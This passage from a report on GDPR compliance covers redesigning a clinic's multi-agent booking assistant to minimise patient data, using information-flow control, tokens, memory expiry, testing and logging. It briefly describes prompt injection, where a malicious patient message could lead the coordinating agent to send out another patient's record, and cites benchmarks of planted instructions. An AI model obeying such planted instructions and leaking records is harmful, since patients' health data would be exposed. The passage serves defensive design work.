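This protects data from outsiders but does little for minimisation inside the clinic. If the clinic called a minimiser once for each worker, the minimiser would read all 12 fields three times and the workers would receive eight fields in total. That makes 44 field deliveries, compared with the 36 that the original system sent to the workers.

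A minimiser without memory or tools is a safer recipient than a worker, but the clinic does not need one to select fields from a structured record. Ordinary code can select them by name, without a model reading the values. Bagdasarian and colleagues had good reason to reject fixed lists for a general assistant, because nobody could write one for every situation it might meet, but the clinic has only three narrow tasks.

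Free text is different because a filter must read it to check it, but the clinic can still limit what else the filter receives. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a checking model separate from the agent receives only the proposed output and the relevant sensitive records. Code starts the check whenever the agent tries to write to an outside destination or share data with one, so a tricked agent cannot skip it.

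The clinic should run such a filter on its own servers, since another company hosting it would become a further recipient of the data. The filter should also return only "pass" or "block", because an explanation such as "blocked because the patient has diabetes" would put the diagnosis into the log.

### Tokens in place of identities

The AEPD recommends one-time tokens for the people who use an agent system, so that components and outside services cannot build profiles of them. The clinic can do the same for its patients with code that creates a random number for each booking, puts it in the prompts instead of the patient's name, and restores the name when the reminder goes out. A permanent patient number would protect patients less, because anyone with the logs could use it to follow one person through years of appointments.

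When software expects data in a particular format, Ogundoyin and Ikram use format-preserving encryption, which turns a phone number, for example, into another string that looks like a phone number. The method did not work properly for three-digit credit scores, which came out longer than the originals because it needs a larger range of possible values.

Like any pseudonym, a token does not hide the patient's identity if the rest of the text reveals it, and it does not reduce the amount of data a worker receives.

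### Divided memory and expiry dates

To create the memory compartments that the AEPD recommends, the controller can use physically separate stores, strict logical divisions, or a search that returns only entries with the right tags. The search is the weakest option because one wrong tag can expose another patient's data to an agent.

The clinic could open an empty compartment for each booking and delete it when the booking is complete. Lessons for later bookings would go into a separate store of rules, which should contain no patient data. A model that writes its own rules could still include patient data in them, for example "allow forty minutes for the mayor's back treatment", so a member of staff should approve each new rule.

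Navaie recommends keeping long-term memory off by default and labelling each entry with a purpose and an expiry date. The AEPD says these deadlines should differ by data category and by component. It also points out that switching memory off is not the same as telling the model in a prompt to ignore what it has stored.

Expiry fails when a copy is kept longer than the original. If an agent summarises an entry on Monday and the entry expires on Tuesday, the summary remains. The clinic can prevent this by giving every summary the earliest expiry date among its sources. Backups take longer to clear, so Navaie proposes deleting expired data from them later, and deleting it again whenever someone restores a backup.

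### Tracking data after an agent has read them

*Information-flow control* governs what happens to data after an agent has read them, which a need-to-know list cannot do. The software labels each piece of data, updates the labels as data are combined, and checks them before an agent acts.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system of this kind. A label can list everyone who may read a document. If the software combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result. In the clinic, for example, the coordinator and the scheduler might be allowed to read the urgency rating, while the coordinator and the insurance checker might be allowed to read the policy number. A text based on both the rating and the policy number could then go only to the coordinator.

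Data is hard to track through a language model because the model mixes everything in its context, so strict tracking has to assume that each output depends on every input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the resulting "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless. If the clinic's coordinator read all 12 fields, strict tracking would stop it from sending anything to any worker.

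FIDES can keep data out of the main model's context by storing a tool's output in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. For example, the model can have the software send a policy number to an insurer without seeing the number. If the main model needs information about a variable's contents, a separate model without tools reads them and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

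With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Even with policy checks switched off, FIDES reduced task performance by 6.3%. These tests concern attacks, so they do not show how much ordinary over-sharing FIDES would prevent.

The research system CaMeL also separates planning from data processing. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL tracks which values depend on which others and checks its policies at each tool call. An extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and tool data between agents through separate channels, so the data never enter the receiving planner's instructions.

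*SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. If the clinic's policy left out the calendar's notes field, a diagnosis could still end up there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends using labels in addition to least-privilege access, which lets each component reach only what it needs. Lists and fixed fields would provide most of the protection for the clinic's narrow tasks. Labels are more useful for a general assistant, because nobody can list its needs in advance.

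### The clinic's system rebuilt

The clinic's original coordinator read whatever patients wrote, could open their records and acted without supervision. A malicious message could therefore make it send out another patient's record. The AEPD warns against combining all three and recommends the "Rule of 2", a minimum standard from cybersecurity, which lets an agent have at most two of them without further safeguards: uncontrolled input, access to sensitive data and the ability to act automatically.

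In the new system, a booking works like this:

1. The patient logs in and writes about her knee. Code creates a token for the booking and opens an empty memory compartment.
2. An intake model reads her message and fills in a form with the type of appointment, her preferred days and whether the reminder should be neutral. It cannot open records, and her remark about her employer goes no further.
3. The coordinator plans the booking from the form and the token.
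4. Code gives the scheduler the urgency rating and preferred times from her record.
5. The insurance checker's model prepares a query with placeholders. Code inserts her name, birth date, insurer and policy number as the query leaves for the insurer.
6. A fixed template produces the reminder, and code adds her name and phone number.
7. A gate compares every message with the lists and sends anything unexpected to a receptionist.
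8. Code deletes the compartment when the booking is complete.

The clinic's language models now receive two fields from the patient's record, compared with 48 field deliveries before. Ordinary code handles the other six fields that the job needs. The clinic no longer uses a language model to write reminders, because a message stating the appointment time does not need one.

The new design is less flexible. A patient's request for two appointments on one day with an interpreter at both may not fit the form, and a receptionist will then have to help her. The intake model can also choose the wrong appointment type, and the coordinator can no longer correct this by looking at her diagnosis. The app should therefore show her the completed form before it books anything.

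### Whether the clinic may refuse a measure as too new or too costly

A supervisory authority could hardly criticise the clinic for not using RECONS, because a research prototype is not yet state of the art. But most of the redesign uses long-established techniques (database permissions, forms, random tokens and deletion dates), and the AEPD now recommends measures of this kind specifically for agents.

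Published code is a less certain case. Microsoft's researchers offer a tutorial for FIDES, and anyone can download AgentLeak, but a clinic could fairly say that free code is not yet a product it can run safely with patients. That argument weakens once a vendor maintains the code and similar organisations use it.

The clinic might also object that the internal filter lowered task success by 4.7 percentage points in the test. At 200 bookings a day, that would mean about nine more failed bookings, with a 95% confidence interval of two to 16. If a receptionist needs five minutes to repair each one, nine would take about 45 minutes a day. The clinic may count this staff time as a cost when it chooses a measure.

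The clinic can reject this filter if fixed fields protect patients equally well and cause fewer failures, but it cannot use cost to justify having no measure at all. If failed bookings delayed urgent treatment, that would be a stronger objection to the filter than cost, though adding the missing field would usually prevent those failures.

### Showing that the measures work

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Large-scale processing of health data is one of the article's examples. The AEPD says that using agents does not always require an assessment, but that a controller with an existing assessment should review it when introducing agents. With 50,000 bookings a year, the clinic would be unwise to assume that it doesn't need an assessment.

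The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out the measures to address those risks. For the clinic, the description should include every hop between components, and the allowed sets can support the section on necessity. If the risk stays high despite the measures, Article 36 requires the clinic to consult the supervisory authority before it starts processing.

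The clinic must also update the record of processing activities that Article 30 requires. Using agents can change the categories of data, recipients, foreign transfers and deletion periods listed there. The GDPR sets only a minimum for this record, so the AEPD suggests adding whatever helps the controller manage its agents. The clinic could add each allowed set and the date it last changed.

These documents describe what the system should do. *Performance indicators* measure what it does, and the clinic could track these:

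- the share of test bookings in which any component received an unneeded field, counted separately for messages, tool calls, memory and logs
- the share of blocked messages that contained only necessary data
- the age of the oldest entry in each memory
- the number of bookings that receptionists had to complete

Navaie recommends measuring the gate's precision and recall. Suppose the clinic plants unneeded data in 100 messages, and the gate blocks 120 messages, including 90 of those 100. Its recall is 90% (90 of the 100 planted messages), and its precision is 75% (90 of the 120 blocked messages). The clinic needs both figures because a gate that blocked everything would have perfect recall but make booking impossible.

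To get these numbers, the clinic has to test its internal channels. Hahn and Alva suggest questions to answer before launch in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (2026), such as whether an agent opens data outside its task, keeps data unnecessarily, or leaves enough evidence to reconstruct what it did. The clinic can answer them by running tests with invented patients. It gives each patient a full record, runs a booking, captures everything each component receives, and compares it with the allowed sets.

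The number of leaks found in the captured text depends heavily on the search method. In a test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, a search for planted marker strings found only 8% of leaks. Adding patterns for identifiers raised this to 18%, and adding a language model that recognises paraphrases raised it to 93%.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the clinic runs 300 test bookings and finds no over-sharing. If the true over-sharing rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%. When no over-sharing is found, dividing three by the number of test bookings gives almost the same limit.

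A rate of 1% would still affect two bookings a day, or 500 over 250 working days. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 clean runs.

The calculation also assumes that the search finds every leak. If it finds 93% of them, the limit rises slightly, to about 1.1%. If the clinic searches only for marker strings and finds 8% of leaks, the system could be over-sharing in roughly 12% of bookings even if the search found no leaks in 300 runs.

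The test bookings must also resemble real ones. If one booking in 200 involves an interpreter, a random set of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none. The clinic should therefore test unusual kinds of booking separately. If it finds a leak and corrects the system, it needs 300 new bookings, because a system adjusted to pass the old ones may fail on others.

The result holds only for the version tested. The AEPD recommends "golden testing", which is repeating a fixed set of inputs and comparing the results with a reference known to be correct. It also wants controllers to decide when updates go live and to be able to return to an earlier version. The clinic can rerun its fixed set whenever the model's host announces a change, and use new bookings to estimate the rate again.

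Navaie suggests introducing a gate in stages. The gate first runs in "shadow mode", where it records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. It then starts blocking, first on a small share of the traffic and later on all of it. Shadow mode on real bookings would allow the over-sharing to continue, so the clinic should use invented patients for as much of that stage as possible.

### Logging enough to prove compliance

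A full log of the agents' messages would be good evidence, but it would also be another store of patients' data. The AEPD recommends recording the information that agents process and the sources they consult, so that their work can be traced. It also suggests keeping the inputs and the data passed between steps, so that decisions can be repeated. But for components that serve several kinds of processing, such as a language model, it advises a "no log" policy. These components would record only where a request came from and what type it was, and each kind of processing would have its own log under its own rules.

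The clinic can apply the necessity test to its log as to any other component. The log needs to show which data went where and why, but it does not need the values themselves. An entry could record that at 10:02 code sent the scheduler the urgency rating and preferred times for booking 4821, under version 7 of the list. Such a log would have revealed the problem with the original coordinator immediately, because every entry for the reminder writer would have listed 12 fields.

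The same entries would help the clinic tell a patient when and why its software consulted her record. After a breach, they would show whose diagnoses had gone to the affected component.

A log of field names cannot show what someone wrote in free text. The clinic could keep the full messages from ten randomly chosen bookings a day, encrypt them and delete them after five working days. It would then hold messages from at most 50 bookings at any time, whereas the original log gained 1,600 copies of patients' records a day. Staff who read the whole sample would check 300 real bookings in six weeks. El Yagoubi and colleagues took similar precautions in their tests, encrypting the recorded runs and storing the judge's results without the sensitive values.

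To make its tests repeatable, the clinic can keep complete recordings of test bookings for as long as it likes, because invented patients have no personal data. If a real booking goes wrong, staff can often recreate it with an invented patient whose record has the same features.

Some disputes will remain difficult. A patient might claim that an agent received a remark about her treatment a year earlier, after the message has been deleted. The clinic could show only its field log, its test results and the rules in force that day, and it might lose because it bears the burden of proof. A log of every message would give it better evidence, but recital 64 says that a controller should not keep personal data solely to be able to respond to potential requests, and such a log would bring back the problem the redesign was meant to solve.
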